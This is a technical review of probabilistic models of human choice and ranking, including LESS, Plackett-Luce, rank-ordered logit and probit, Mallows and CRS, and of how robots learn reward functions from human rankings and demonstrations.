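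### A choice rule for crowded trajectories

In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) argue that the duplicates problem is worse in robotics than in consumer choice. Trajectories form a continuum, so almost every one has close neighbours, but some have many more than others. A path through a narrow gap between two obstacles, for example, has few. Under the Luce-Shepard rule, each neighbour counts as a separate option, so a type of motion becomes more probable merely because it has many slight variations.

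Their alternative, LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), starts from the *attribute rule*, which the economist Faruk Gul and colleagues proposed for choices among bundles of attributes. A person first picks an attribute x with probability proportional to its value w(x), and then picks one of the options that have it:

P(o) = the sum, over the attributes x of option o, of [w(x) / total value of all attributes on offer] × [s(x, o) / total of s(x, ·) over all options]

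The intensity s(x, o) is usually 1 if the option has the attribute and 0 if it does not. If "Beethoven" has a value of 3 and "Debussy" a value of 2, the Debussy recording has a 40% chance of being chosen, however many recordings of Beethoven's Eighth are available. If each option has just one attribute and no two options share an attribute, the rule is the same as Luce's.

Bobu and colleagues treat the whole feature list Φ(ξ) as a trajectory's single attribute, with a value of exp(R(ξ)). Trajectories with identical features then divide one share among themselves. This would do nothing for two paths that differ by a centimetre, so the next step replaces the all-or-nothing match with a similarity that fades with distance:

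s(ξ, ξ′) ∝ exp(−‖Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ′)‖² / (2σ²))

Adding up a trajectory's similarity to everything on offer, including itself, gives a measure of how crowded its neighbourhood is, which they call its density. The LESS rule divides the exponentiated reward by this density:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / density(ξ)

For a continuous space, the sum becomes an integral. The *bandwidth* σ determines how close two trajectories must be to count as similar. Bobu and colleagues choose the σ that makes the sampled trajectories most probable under the resulting density estimate. The calculation must leave out each trajectory's similarity to itself, because otherwise the best σ would always be zero.

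Under LESS, the odds of choosing trajectory x over trajectory y are exp(R(x) − R(y)) × density(y) / density(x). Both densities depend on which other trajectories are available, so the odds can change when the choice set does. Suppose one path goes left around an obstacle, three go right, and all four have the same reward. If the right-hand paths are completely dissimilar, each path has a 25% chance of being chosen, as under Luce's rule. If they are identical, the left path has a 50% chance. If the similarity between any two right-hand paths is half its maximum, each of the three has a density of 2 and the left path has a 40% chance.

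### Left or right around an obstacle

To test LESS on people, Bobu and colleagues needed a prediction that didn't require knowing anyone's reward function. They recruited 80 people online, showed them paths across a grid with an obstacle in the middle, and told them to keep the path short and avoid the obstacle. One group saw a left path and a right path that mirrored each other, plus a longer path straight through the obstacle as an attention check. The other group saw the same paths and two more on the right, with the same length, colour and number of turns as the original right path. Three people failed the attention check, leaving 40 in the first group and 37 in the second.

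In the first group, 47.5% chose the left path, so the odds for left were 0.475 / 0.525, or 0.905 to one. Luce's rule uses only these odds. With three equally good paths on the right, it predicts that 0.905 / (0.905 + 3), or 23%, will choose left. LESS treats the three as copies with a density of 3, so its prediction stays at 47.5%. In the second group, 41% chose left.

In a chi-square test, the data differed significantly from Luce's prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). Failing to find a difference doesn't establish agreement, so Bobu and colleagues also calculated how closely the data could show the true shares to match each prediction. For the left path's share, the margins were about 16 percentage points for LESS and 28 for Luce's rule, neither of which is very close.

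The difference from Luce's rule is also less certain than the chi-square test suggests, because the test treats 47.5% as exact although it comes from only 40 people. If we allow for sampling error in both groups, the second group's odds are about 1.8 standard errors from Luce's prediction (p ≈ 0.08).

Different people saw the two sets, so the result may also come from differences between people. Suppose half of them prefer going left by eleven to one, and the other half prefer going right by the same odds. If each person obeys Luce's rule, the left path gets 50% of the choices in the first set. In the second set, it gets 11/14 of the choices from people who prefer left and 1/34 from people who prefer right, or 41% overall. Some people may well have preferences this strong. To distinguish this explanation from LESS, researchers would have to show both sets to the same people repeatedly, as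 in the rectangle experiments.

Both models predicted that people would choose the three right-hand paths equally often, but participants somewhat favoured the one that spent the most time in the rightmost column. Bobu and colleagues suspect that people cared about something the models left out, such as distance from the obstacle.

### Learning from demonstrations with LESS

A better model of choice should also help a robot infer rewards. Bobu and colleagues first checked this in a simulated grid with two objects, where the robot had to learn whether to stay close to each one or keep away. They generated demonstrations from LESS and from the Luce-Shepard rule, using eight reward functions and 150 random seeds, which made 1,200 sets of demonstrations per rule. The robot then analysed every set twice, once with each rule. Whichever rule had generated the demonstrations, the robot gave the true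 reward function a higher posterior probability when it used that same rule. The choice of rule therefore affects how well the robot infers rewards, but the simulation cannot show which rule people follow, so that part of the argument depends on the path study.

The Luce-Shepard rule gives a demonstration in a crowded region a low probability under many reward functions, because it has so many good neighbours, and the robot learns too little from it. A demonstration in an empty region has too much influence. In one case, most of the demonstrations stayed far from both objects, but two passed close to the lower one. The Luce-Shepard robot learned almost nothing from those two because they lay in a denser region, and it inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid both objects. This happened to be correct, but if the two unusual paths had been in the empty region, the robot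 would have inferred the wrong preference with equal confidence.

LESS requires the robot to know which features make trajectories seem similar to people, including features that don't affect the reward. In another simulation, the demonstrator's sense of similarity also depended on the path's average position, a feature unknown to the robot. LESS still did better than Luce's rule on demonstrations generated by LESS. But if the hidden feature made every path seem unique, people following LESS would behave as Luce's rule predicts, and the advantage could disappear.

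The last test used a real arm with seven joints. Twelve people guided it by hand as it carried a coffee mug, keeping the mug close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. The robot has to compare a demonstration with the alternatives to calculate its probability, but an arm has too many possible motions to list, so Bobu and colleagues used random samples of 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 trajectories. They drew ten samples of each size and measured how much the robot's posterior varied from one sample to another.

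With one demonstration at a time, LESS gave more consistent answers in the laptop task for samples of up to 100 trajectories, but the methods did not differ for larger samples. LESS also did better in the table task. In the task about the person's own body, the methods differed only at 1,000 trajectories, perhaps because those demonstrations were more ambiguous.

When the robot combined all twelve people's demonstrations of a task, the result reversed, and LESS was less consistent than the Luce-Shepard rule, most clearly with the smallest samples. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to the same uneven weighting. Among twelve demonstrations, one or more will probably lie in an empty region and dominate the Luce-Shepard estimate, which makes it stable as long as those few agree. A stable estimate is not necessarily accurate, since a robot that ignored its data would be perfectly consistent.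 The study could not measure accuracy because it had no access to the participants' real rewards.

### Near-duplicates in a ranking

In a ranking query, the robot doesn't have to sample the alternatives, because the query specifies exactly which clips the person saw. Near-duplicate clips can still cause errors in the robot's inferences, and those errors depend on which part of the ranking it uses.

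Imagine that a person ranks one left path and three near-identical right paths with equal rewards. She decides which side looks better, each side winning half the time, and puts the three right paths together in random order. The left path therefore comes first in half her rankings and last in the other half. The Plackett-Luce model expects it in each of the four places a quarter of the time. If the robot fits a single reward for the left path and sets the reward of the right ones to zero, it gets a different result from each kind of data:

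| Data used | Estimated reward of the left path |
|---|---|
| First places only | 1.10 |
| Full rankings, Plackett-Luce | −0.42 |
| Pairs taken from the rankings | 0 |

Only the paired comparisons give the correct answer. With first places alone, the robot overrates the left path because it beats three rivals so often. With full rankings, the robot underrates the left path because the formula counts a last place as three separate defeats, although the person made only one judgement about the two sides.

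In the Plackett-Luce model, as in any other random utility model, adding duplicates to a query does not change the odds that one clip is ranked above another. The order of two clips depends only on how good those two seem, even if the errors are correlated. When queries are likely to contain many similar clips, there is therefore good reason to split rankings into pairs, despite the small loss of information. But splitting does not protect against attraction and compromise effects, in which a third clip changes how good the other two seem.

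LESS would not necessarily model rankings better than Luce's rule. Suppose the robot used LESS at every stage of ranking one left path and three identical right paths. The left path would have a one-half chance of being chosen at each stage until it was placed, so it would rank above any given right path 71% of the time, even though the two have the same reward and would split evenly in a pairwise comparison. Bobu and colleagues asked for single choices, not rankings, so their data do not show whether people rank this way, sort whole groups at once or do something else.

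A robot can also avoid the duplicates problem by building each query from clearly distinct trajectories, but this would not prevent a compromise effect. If a query contains a slow, a medium and a fast clip, some people may put the medium one first only because it is in the middle. In the banana task, the robot would attribute this choice to the y(1 − y) feature and conclude that these people like medium speeds.

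## Survey rankings and the assumption of repeated first choices

Most of the experiments with near-copies and decoys asked for a single choice, so they tested the axiom but not the ranking postulate. If the postulate holds, the option a person ranks third is the one she would choose first if her top two were removed. Surveys in which people rank products, foods or candidates provide a better test of the postulate.

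### One ranking as several choices

Economists and marketing researchers arrived at the Plackett-Luce model independently, according to *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*. Economists call it the *rank-ordered logit*, and marketing researchers call it the *exploded logit*. The manual entry for Stata's *cmrologit* command, which fits the model, lists both as other names for Plackett-Luce.

"Exploded" refers to splitting each ranking into separate choices. *Survey Statistics* (2026) gives the example of a voter who ranks three candidates in the order Other, Left, Right. The researcher turns this ranking into two records, one in which the voter chose Other from all three candidates and one in which she chose Left from Left and Right. Ordinary software for single choices can then analyse the records. If the model is right, the same weights explain both choices, and the second record can be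 treated as a real first choice between Left and Right.

To test this, researchers give each place in the ranking its own weights. For K options, the probability of a ranking becomes

the product, for m from 1 to K − 1, of exp(ωₘ·Φ(ξₘ)) / [exp(ωₘ·Φ(ξₘ)) + … + exp(ωₘ·Φ(ξ_K))]

They fit this version twice, first with all the ωₘ equal and then with each free to differ. A likelihood-ratio test checks whether the free version fits better than chance would explain. For six banana clips, the free version has 65 weights instead of 13, so the test needs many more rankings than one person is likely to give. A simpler check is to fit the ordinary model to first places only, then to the top two places, and so on, and see whether the weights change.

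### Weights that shrink down the list

The weights often change with the number of places used to estimate them. Chapman and Staelin reported this for their own estimates in 1982. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, studied demand for mobile and portable telephones and observed that the weights often shrink steadily towards zero as lower places are added to the analysis. Shrinking all the weights in proportion is equivalent to lowering β. Hausman and Ruud concluded that people rank their favourites more carefully than the rest.

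Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and Shiroishi found in 1992 that the weights on the options' attributes shrank in later picks, but the constants, which measure an option's appeal apart from those attributes, did not all shrink with them. A single β that falls with each pick can't explain this. Their model allows the way people decide to change from one place in the ranking to the next.

The usual explanation for these results is that ranking many options is hard, so people get less reliable as they go down the list. This would be a problem for robots that learn from rankings, because most of the information in a full ranking comes from the places below the first.

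### Careful people who look careless

Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, offer another explanation. If people's errors do not follow the Gumbel distribution, the weights can shrink even when people are equally careful throughout the ranking.

In one example, options A, B and C have rewards of 2.22, 1.11 and 0. A person forms one noisy impression of each option and sorts the options by those impressions. Her errors are normal, with the same standard deviation as standard Gumbel errors. With enough data, fitting Luce's rule to her first choices gives A and B rewards of 2.33 and 1.30, while fitting the Plackett-Luce model to her full rankings gives 1.97 and 0.95. An analyst who saw only these estimates would wrongly think she had rushed her second pick.

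The ranking probabilities that Yan and Yoo calculated show where the shrinkage comes from:

| Choice | Offered as a fresh pair | Left over after the first pick | Luce's rule, fitted to first choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over C | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| A over C | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| A over B | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Suppose a person ranks trajectories A, B and C, and generally prefers B to C. If A comes first, B probably did not make an exceptionally good impression, since it would then have been likely to come first itself. The same applies to C, but less strongly, because even an exceptionally good impression would less often have put C first. With Gumbel errors, the effects on B and C cancel exactly, so the probability that B ranks above C is the same as if the person had compared only those two.

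Yan and Yoo also simulated how often the likelihood-ratio test would wrongly classify such people as inconsistent. With normal errors and three options, the test rejected equal weights in 20% of samples of 100 rankings and in 78% of samples of 500. With Gumbel errors, the rejection rate was about 5%, as intended. They then simulated 1,195 customers each ranking four electricity suppliers, using weights estimated from a real survey. With normal errors, the test rejected equal weights across all places in 99% of samples, and the estimated β for the third pick was only 59% of that for the first.

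This reply defends the people but not the Plackett-Luce model. The person in the example violates the ranking postulate, because she prefers B to C 73% of the time when she sees only those two but 70% when they are left over. The violation also affects predictions. She puts C first 6.7% of the time. The model fit to her first choices reproduces that figure exactly, but the model fit to her full rankings predicts 9.3%.

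What a robot should do depends on the explanation. If people get careless, the robot should give less weight to the lower places in their rankings. If the errors follow a different distribution, those places may still be informative, but the robot needs a different formula to use them.

### Carelessness or the wrong noise

If the shape of the noise causes the shrinkage, a model that assumes a better shape should remove it. Nair, Bhat and colleagues tested this in *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis* by comparing the rank-ordered logit with a *rank-ordered probit*, which assumes normal errors. They let the amount of noise vary by place in the ranking in both models.

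Nair and colleagues' smaller dataset contains rankings of six gaming platforms by 91 Dutch students. Under the logit, the second, fourth and fifth picks were noisier than the first at the 10% significance level. Under the probit, none of the differences was significant. Nair and colleagues say this very strongly implies that the logit's assumptions caused the shrinkage. That conclusion seems too strong for 91 students, since the probit estimates also pointed towards noisier lower picks.

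The larger dataset has 903 rankings from a Hong Kong survey in which operators of public light buses ranked four hypothetical vehicles. Here the later picks were significantly noisier even under the probit, but the difference was much smaller than under the logit. Most plausibly, people become somewhat less reliable in their later picks, and the logit overstates the decline. The probit also fitted the full rankings better in both datasets.

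The probit still assumes a particular shape for the errors, and it has the opposite problem when that shape is wrong. When Nair and colleagues simulated Gumbel errors, the probit weights grew as lower places entered the analysis. A cleaner test would not assume any shape. *Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data* (Yan and Yoo, 2019) develops an estimator that requires only that, of any two options, people more often rank the one with the higher reward above the other. Its weights are those that put as many pairs as possible in the order people gave. If people rank consistently, using more places should leave these weights unchanged, apart from sampling error.

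However, the estimator recovers only the ratios between weights and needs a lot of data. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of people, so halving the error takes eight times as many people, compared with four times for the usual methods. A smoothed version converges faster under stronger assumptions. Hausman and Ruud had already tried a similar estimator, which worked only for attributes that vary continuously, such as price. Their estimator provided some evidence of stable weights, according to Yan and Yoo.

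An experiment could also test for fatigue by asking half the participants to rank from worst to best. If attention fades during the task, the noisiest positions should move to the top of the list. If people sort a single set of impressions, the direction should make no difference, however the noise is distributed. The test would not rule out a third possibility, that people have vaguer opinions about things they dislike.

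### Giving the lower places less weight

Hausman and Ruud's own remedy keeps one set of weights but gives each place in the ranking its own β, which is fixed at 1 for the first pick and estimated from the data for the others. Suppose clips A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and β is 0.5 for the second pick. The person then picks B over C with probability 0.622 instead of 0.731, and the probability of the ranking A, B, C falls from 0.486 to 0.414. For six clips, the robot has to estimate four extra values of β.

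In the work by Nair and colleagues, letting the noise vary by place improved the logit's overall fit but made predictions of the last place worse. A robot that mainly needs to know which motions to avoid might do better with a single β. The model with varying noise also can't be interpreted as a person sorting one set of noisy impressions. Yan and Yoo point out that the person would have to form new impressions of the remaining options before each pick.

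Another option is to use only the top few places in each ranking. Hausman and Ruud suggested this but found no general rule for how many to keep, because the answer depended on the product and the number of options. Dropping the lower places can discard a lot of information. In Yan and Yoo's simulations with five options and Gumbel errors, full rankings from 100 people gave about the same precision as first choices from 300.

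Both remedies treat everyone alike, although some people may rank carefully to the end while others stop taking care after choosing their favourite. Fok, Paap and Van Dijk addressed this in 2012 with a model in which people differ in their ability to rank. In a simple version, suppose 70% of people follow the Plackett-Luce model throughout, and the other 30% choose their favourite in the same way but order the rest at random. With the same three clips, the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.7 × 0.486 + 0.3 × 0.665 × 0.5 = 0.440.

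A mixture like this lets the robot learn how much to trust each person. If someone ranks the trajectories A, C, B, the probability that she is a careful ranker drops from 70% to 56%. After several rankings, the robot could give full weight to the lower places in a careful person's rankings and largely ignore those in a careless person's. The calculation assumes that the robot already has a good estimate of the rewards, since otherwise it could mistake unusual tastes for carelessness.

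### The Mallows model

The alternatives so far change the noise. The *Mallows model* instead does away with rewards and describes a population by a reference order σ₀ and a concentration θ:

P(σ) ∝ exp(−θ × τ(σ, σ₀))

Here τ is *Kendall's distance*, the number of pairs whose order differs between the ranking σ and the reference order σ₀. If θ is zero, every ranking is equally probable, and as θ grows, people agree more closely with the reference order.

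Suppose the reference order is A, B, C and θ is 0.69, so each reversed pair halves the probability. The ranking A, B, C then has probability 0.381. The rankings B, A, C and A, C, B each reverse one pair and have probability 0.190. The rankings B, C, A and C, A, B each reverse two pairs and have probability 0.095. The ranking C, B, A reverses all three pairs and has probability 0.048.

The example also shows the model's main weakness, which is that it penalizes swapping A with B exactly as much as swapping B with C. It therefore cannot represent a person who loves A and barely distinguishes between B and C. The model also has no features in this basic form, so a robot couldn't use it to predict how a person would rank a new trajectory.

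### Letting the remaining options matter

In *Learning Rich Rankings*, Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander keep the idea of a ranking as a series of choices but drop Luce's axiom. Their *contextual repeated selection* model (CRS) makes an option's appeal depend on what else is still available:

P(x, S) ∝ exp(the sum of u(x, z) over all other options z in S)

The number u(x, z) measures how much the presence of z raises or lowers the appeal of x. If z affects every option equally, the model reduces to Plackett-Luce. With n options there are n(n − 1) such numbers, which is too many for large collections. A version with fewer numbers gives each option two lists of length r, the first for its effect on other options and the second for their effect on it. u(x, z) is then the dot product of z's first list and x's second list.

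Seshadri and his co-authors fitted the models to four fifths of each dataset, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every fifth. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of the test rankings, where lower is better. A gap of 0.69 means one model gave a typical test ranking twice the probability the other did.

| Dataset | Plackett-Luce | CRS, r = 8 | Mallows |
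|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi preferences | 14.24 | 13.47 | 22.23 |
| Dublin North election | 8.36 | 7.59 | 11.65 |
| Dublin West election | 6.36 | 5.86 | 7.21 |
| Meath election | 8.46 | 7.56 | 11.85 |
| PrefLib, complete rankings | 5.52 | 5.54 | 7.05 |
| PrefLib, incomplete rankings | 4.1 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| NASCAR races | 113.0 | 102.6 | 238.5 |
| LETOR search results | 12.2 | 9.8 | 22.5 |

CRS gave a typical sushi ranking about 2.2 times the probability that Plackett-Luce did, and a typical Meath ballot about 2.5 times. It had no advantage on the complete rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. The race results and search rankings are not preferences, so they are weak evidence of how people rank what they like.

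The Mallows scores are not a fair test of that model. Guessing at random among all orders of the sushi survey's ten kinds of sushi would score 15.10. A Mallows model with θ = 0 does exactly this, so the worse score of 22.23 suggests a problem with the fit. Finding the best reference order is computationally hard in general, and the researchers used a quick approximation. They note that the model performed poorly "at least fit this way".

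In the three Irish elections, CRS predicted voters' first choices about as well as Plackett-Luce did, but it predicted their second and third choices better. Greater noise in the lower places would not easily explain this difference, because no model can predict pure noise. The second and third choices followed a pattern that Plackett-Luce missed. The researchers suggest that many voters rank one party's candidates and then stop.

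Party loyalty can produce this result even if no individual voter's preferences depend on context. Suppose there are two Red and two Blue candidates. Half the voters rank both Reds first and the other half rank both Blues first, with random order within each party. A voter who picks a Red first always picks the other Red next, but Plackett-Luce gives that candidate only a one in three chance of being picked next. In CRS, we can set u to −2 between candidates of the same party and 0 otherwise, which raises that chance to 79% once the first Red is removed. This works because the set of remaining candidates shows whom the voter has already picked, and therefore which party she supports.

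With the same numbers, CRS predicts poorly when voters see a new set of candidates. If only the two Reds and one Blue stand, CRS predicts that 79% of voters will choose the Blue, although only half of them support that party. A robot that fitted CRS to pooled rankings could make the same mistake when it showed people a smaller set of clips. For pooled data, a mixture of Plackett-Luce models, which Myers and colleagues use, represents the cause of the pattern more directly.

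CRS also requires more data than Plackett-Luce, and its parameters are specific to particular options. In simulations, the number of rankings that the full model needed grew roughly with the square of the number of options, while for Plackett-Luce it grows in proportion to the number of options. With 351 banana clips, the full model would have 122,850 parameters, none of which would apply to a trajectory outside the collection. To use the model on new trajectories, a roboticist would have to make u depend on the trajectories' features.

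Unlike the people in these surveys and elections, people ranking robot trajectories have to watch a robot move. Someone choosing between buses can reread their prices and ranges before filling in the lower places, whereas someone ranking six clips has to remember them or play them again. That could make the lower places noisier than they were in Hong Kong. But a clip showing fruit falling on the floor is easy to recognise as bad, so last place might be the most reliable. Roboticists could check this by fitting the reward weights to first places alone and comparing them with the weights from full rankings, as Chapman and Staelin did for consumers.

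## Robot experiments with simulated and human rankers

Robot experiments use simulated or human rankers. A *simulated ranker* is a program with known reward weights that draws its rankings at random using a formula. A human ranker watches the robot or clips of it. Nobody knows a human ranker's weights, so researchers can measure the error in the robot's estimate of the weights only in simulation.

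### Simulated pairs of people

Myers and colleagues tested their method on the 351 banana clips and on 1,000 flights from LunarLander, a simple computer game about landing a spacecraft. To get varied flights, they generated ten random reward functions, trained a controller on each and recorded 100 flights per controller. They described each flight with eight features, including its path length, its final distance from the landing pad and its vertical speed at the end.

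In the first simulation, 100 pairs of simulated people ranked six trajectories at a time. The program drew each person's weights independently from the prior the robot used, and the robot wasn't told which of the two had given each ranking. Over 15 queries, the squared error of the robot's weights fell when it fitted two reward functions. When it fitted only one, the median error stayed roughly constant and the mean error rose.

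A single reward function could not describe both people well here. The best one uses the midpoint between their weights, and with d features and this prior, the total squared error at the midpoint still averages d. The robot's progress towards two separate reward functions with only 15 rankings is more informative, because the identifiability theorem assumes unlimited data.

Myers and colleagues then compared three ways of choosing queries, using 75 simulated pairs. They measured the error in the weights and how well the robot predicted answers to random queries. The prediction score is the logarithm of the probability the robot had assigned to the ranking it received, so higher is better. On this score, information gain beat both random queries and volume removal in both tasks. In LunarLander, it reached the same final score with about 35% less data than random queries and 60% less than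 volume removal. With the banana clips, it needed about 25% less data than either.

The results for the error in the weights were less consistent. Information gain was clearly better in LunarLander, where volume removal did worse than random queries, but the methods did not differ significantly on the banana clips. Myers and colleagues suggest that the collection of clips may be too small for the choice of query to matter much, or that the clips make learning easy because almost all of them have an extreme value on some feature.

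They also tried five reward functions with six trajectories per query, although the theorem guarantees identifiability for only two with queries of that size. Information gain again did much better than the alternatives. When the robot assumed the wrong number of reward functions, its predictions were significantly worse only if it assumed one. Assuming seven worked about as well as assuming five, so good predictions from a model with seven groups don't show that users fall into seven groups.

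### Simulated rankers with up to 32 features

*Improving through Interaction* compares information gain with the search method *CMA-ES* (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). In CMA-ES, the robot draws a few behaviours from a normal distribution over feature space and asks the person to rank them. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the highest-ranked behaviours and widens it in directions that have led to improvement. CMA-ES uses only the order of the behaviours, so it needs no response model.

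Behaviours that CMA-ES samples from the same distribution can look too similar to rank easily. The paper's own method, CMA-ES-IG, draws many candidates from that distribution, groups them into one cluster for each place in the query, and shows the centre of each cluster.

Each condition had 100 simulated people, who each ranked four trajectories 30 times. The robot estimated the weights with the Plackett-Luce likelihood, whichever method chose the queries. The table gives the *alignment*, which is the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights, averaged over the 30 rankings. Alignment is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

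| Number of features | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.928 | 0.908 | 0.882 |
| 8 | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.810 |
| 16 | 0.606 | 0.692 | 0.718 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.517 |

Information gain did best with four features and worst with 16 or more. *Regret*, the reward the robot loses by choosing the trajectory it estimates is best, showed the same pattern. The paper cites earlier findings that evolutionary methods tend to do better than Bayesian ones above about ten dimensions.

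This result doesn't count against seeking information in general, because the robot only approximated information gain and had to search a larger space for each query as the number of features grew. With 32 features, the search took about 6.3 seconds per query, compared with 5 milliseconds for CMA-ES-IG.

The methods differed most in the true reward of the trajectories they showed the person. With information gain, the average reward in a query stayed close to zero, whatever the number of features. With CMA-ES-IG, it averaged 0.82 for four features and 0.53 for 32.

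The paper also reports simulations of four more realistic tasks with four features each: landing a spacecraft, driving, designing a robot's face and choosing its voice. It concludes that CMA-ES-IG was at most 0.03 less accurate than the other methods. This is doubtful for the voice task, where the main results give an alignment of 0.801 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.852 for information gain, a gap of 0.05, while the appendix gives 0.93 and 0.94 for what should be the same comparison.

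### Good learning with the wrong model

In both papers, the simulated people follow the Luce-Shepard rule at every step, and the robot interprets their rankings with the same rule, so the response model is correct by construction. Such a simulation can reveal that an algorithm is slow, gets stuck or asks useless questions, but it can't test whether real people rank trajectories this way. The LESS simulations had the same limitation.

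A robot can learn well even from people who violate the model, so success with real people doesn't settle whether they follow it. Suppose again that a robot has to decide whether the rewards of clips A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0 or 0, 1 and 2. The first is true, and the robot interprets every ranking with the Plackett-Luce formula. For three people who rank differently, the table shows how much a ranking adds on average to the log odds in favour of the true rewards.

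| How the person ranks | Log-odds gained per ranking | Typical odds after five rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best first, as the model assumes | 1.87 | 11,600 to 1 |
| Rejects the worst first | 1.80 | 8,100 to 1 |
| Picks a favourite, then orders the rest at random | 1.15 | 315 to 1 |

The robot becomes almost certain of the right answer in all three cases, even though the second and third people violate the model. This only requires that better clips tend to rank higher. The response model matters more when the candidate reward functions are close together, or when the robot's confidence has to be accurate. An experiment that only checks whether the robot learned something useful will rarely reveal that the model is wrong.

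### People ranking six clips

Myers and colleagues ran two online studies with people. In the first, 24 participants ranked LunarLander flights. Before each query, they saw an instruction either to land softly on the pad or to stay in the air as long as possible. The landing instruction appeared 60% of the time, and the robot was never given the instruction that the participant had seen. The rankings therefore came from two different goals, but the researchers had assigned them.

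The second study used the banana clips and people's own preferences. The 26 participants worked in 13 pairs, with one member answering 60% of the queries and the other 40%. Each LunarLander participant and each banana pair ranked 40 sets of six trajectories. The researchers chose 15 of the sets by information gain and another 15 at random, and presented them in mixed order. They also chose the last ten sets at random and used them to test the robot's predictions.

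Choosing queries by information gain led to faster learning than random selection in both studies (p < 0.05). In LunarLander, it took nine or ten queries to predict as well as random selection did after 15, about 35% fewer, as in the simulation. With the banana clips, it took only about 10% fewer, compared with 25% in the simulation, and both methods ended with similar scores. The smaller reduction could mean that people depart from the model in ways that make the chosen queries less useful, or it could be noise, since there were only 13 pairs.

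These figures compare two ways of choosing queries. Both used the Plackett-Luce model to learn from the answers, so the comparison does not test the model against an alternative. It does give the model weak support, because queries chosen with a badly wrong model might have been no better than random ones.

In an appendix to the paper, Myers and colleagues tested more directly what the fitted model can predict. They fitted two reward functions to the 15 random queries and predicted the ten test rankings. For comparison, they built a single reward function by adding up the features of each query's top-ranked trajectory and scaling the result to length one. A robot that guessed would give each of the 720 orders the same probability and score log(1/720), or −6.58.

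| Average log-likelihood of a test ranking | LunarLander | Banana clips |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | −6.58 | −6.58 |
| Single reward function from top choices | −8.23 | −5.21 |
| Two fitted reward functions | −5.91 | −4.70 |

With two reward functions, the robot assigned a typical LunarLander ranking about twice the probability it would have under random guessing, and a typical banana ranking about 6.5 times. People's rankings clearly depend on the features, in roughly the way the robot inferred. But the scores don't show how close the model is to the best possible prediction. A score of −4.70 might be nearly perfect if people are very inconsistent, but a better model could score much higher if they are consistent. Repeating some queries would have helped to distinguish these cases.

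The single reward function is too weak a baseline to show that modeling people's rankings takes two. It ignores the lower five places in every ranking and the features of the clips that lost. Its weight vector also has a fixed length, so it can't be adjusted to how consistent people are. In LunarLander it did worse than guessing, which a properly fitted single reward function could have avoided with small weights. With the banana clips, the two fitted reward functions were not significantly better than this baseline (p = 0.11), perhaps because some of the pairs agreed about the shelves.

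### People teaching real robots

The human study in *Improving through Interaction* used robots that moved in front of the participants. Fourteen people aged 19 to 32 taught a JACO arm to hand them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and taught Blossom, a small tabletop robot, to express happiness, sadness or anger. A neural network had learned four features for the arm and six for Blossom from sampled motions.

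Each query had only three behaviours, to stay within the limits of working memory. Participants could replay them and drag them into order. A pilot study had shown that people needed a way to refer back to earlier behaviours, so the interface also had a box for storing a favourite. If people struggle to remember the behaviours in a longer ranking, some of their errors will come from forgetting rather than from misjudging.

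Every participant used all three methods on both robots. After each trial, they rated how easy the robot was to teach and how much it had adapted to them. After finishing with each robot, they ranked the methods.

| | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| Perceived adaptation | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| Overall preference (0 = last, 2 = first) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

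Participants preferred CMA-ES-IG to both alternatives and thought it adapted more. They found it significantly easier to use than CMA-ES, but not significantly easier than information gain (p = 0.22). This fits the idea that clearly different behaviours are easier to rank. The rating scale runs from 0 to 8 in the main text but from 1 to 7 in the appendix, so the absolute scores are hard to interpret.

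Participants preferred information gain least overall, although it was the most accurate method in the simulations with four features. People seem to want to see the robot improve while they teach it. Someone who thinks the robot is ignoring her may also stop ranking carefully, which would make the data worse.

The study provides almost no evidence about the Plackett-Luce model. The researchers relied on participants' own reports, so they did not test whether the robot could predict new rankings. Both CMA-ES and CMA-ES-IG choose behaviours without using the response model, so the most popular method would have shown people the same kinds of behaviour even if the robot had never calculated the probability of a ranking.

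### The effort of ranking

When a person is nearly indifferent among six clips, ranking them gives about as much information as seven pairwise comparisons. In that case, ranking is more efficient if it takes less than about seven times as long as one comparison.

Rankings are more efficient than pairwise queries if only watching time counts. Each handover by the JACO arm lasted nine seconds, so watching three took 27 seconds and watching two took 18. Watching six would take 54 seconds, three times as long as watching two, and ranking them would yield as much information as seven pairwise queries. But the person also has to decide on an order, and even the best sorting procedure can need ten comparisons to order six items. If each comparison took as much effort as a separate pairwise query, the ranking would take the effort of ten queries to yield the information of seven. The true effort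 is probably between that of three queries and that of ten, so ranking six clips could be more or less efficient than asking pairwise queries.

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured the effort required by a feedback method that falls between pairwise comparison and ranking. Their interface arranges up to a few hundred clips on a circular map by similarity. The person selects two groups of clips and says which is better, without ordering the clips inside each group. The software converts the answer into as many pairwise preferences as there are clips in the larger group.

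Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning used this interface and an ordinary pairwise one for 21 minutes each. They judged clips of a simulated one-legged robot by a fixed rule that put moving to the right first and used height to break ties. Since the rule was known, the researchers could count mistakes.

| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences collected in equal time | baseline | 86.7% more |
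| Preferences that contradicted the rule | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average true reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

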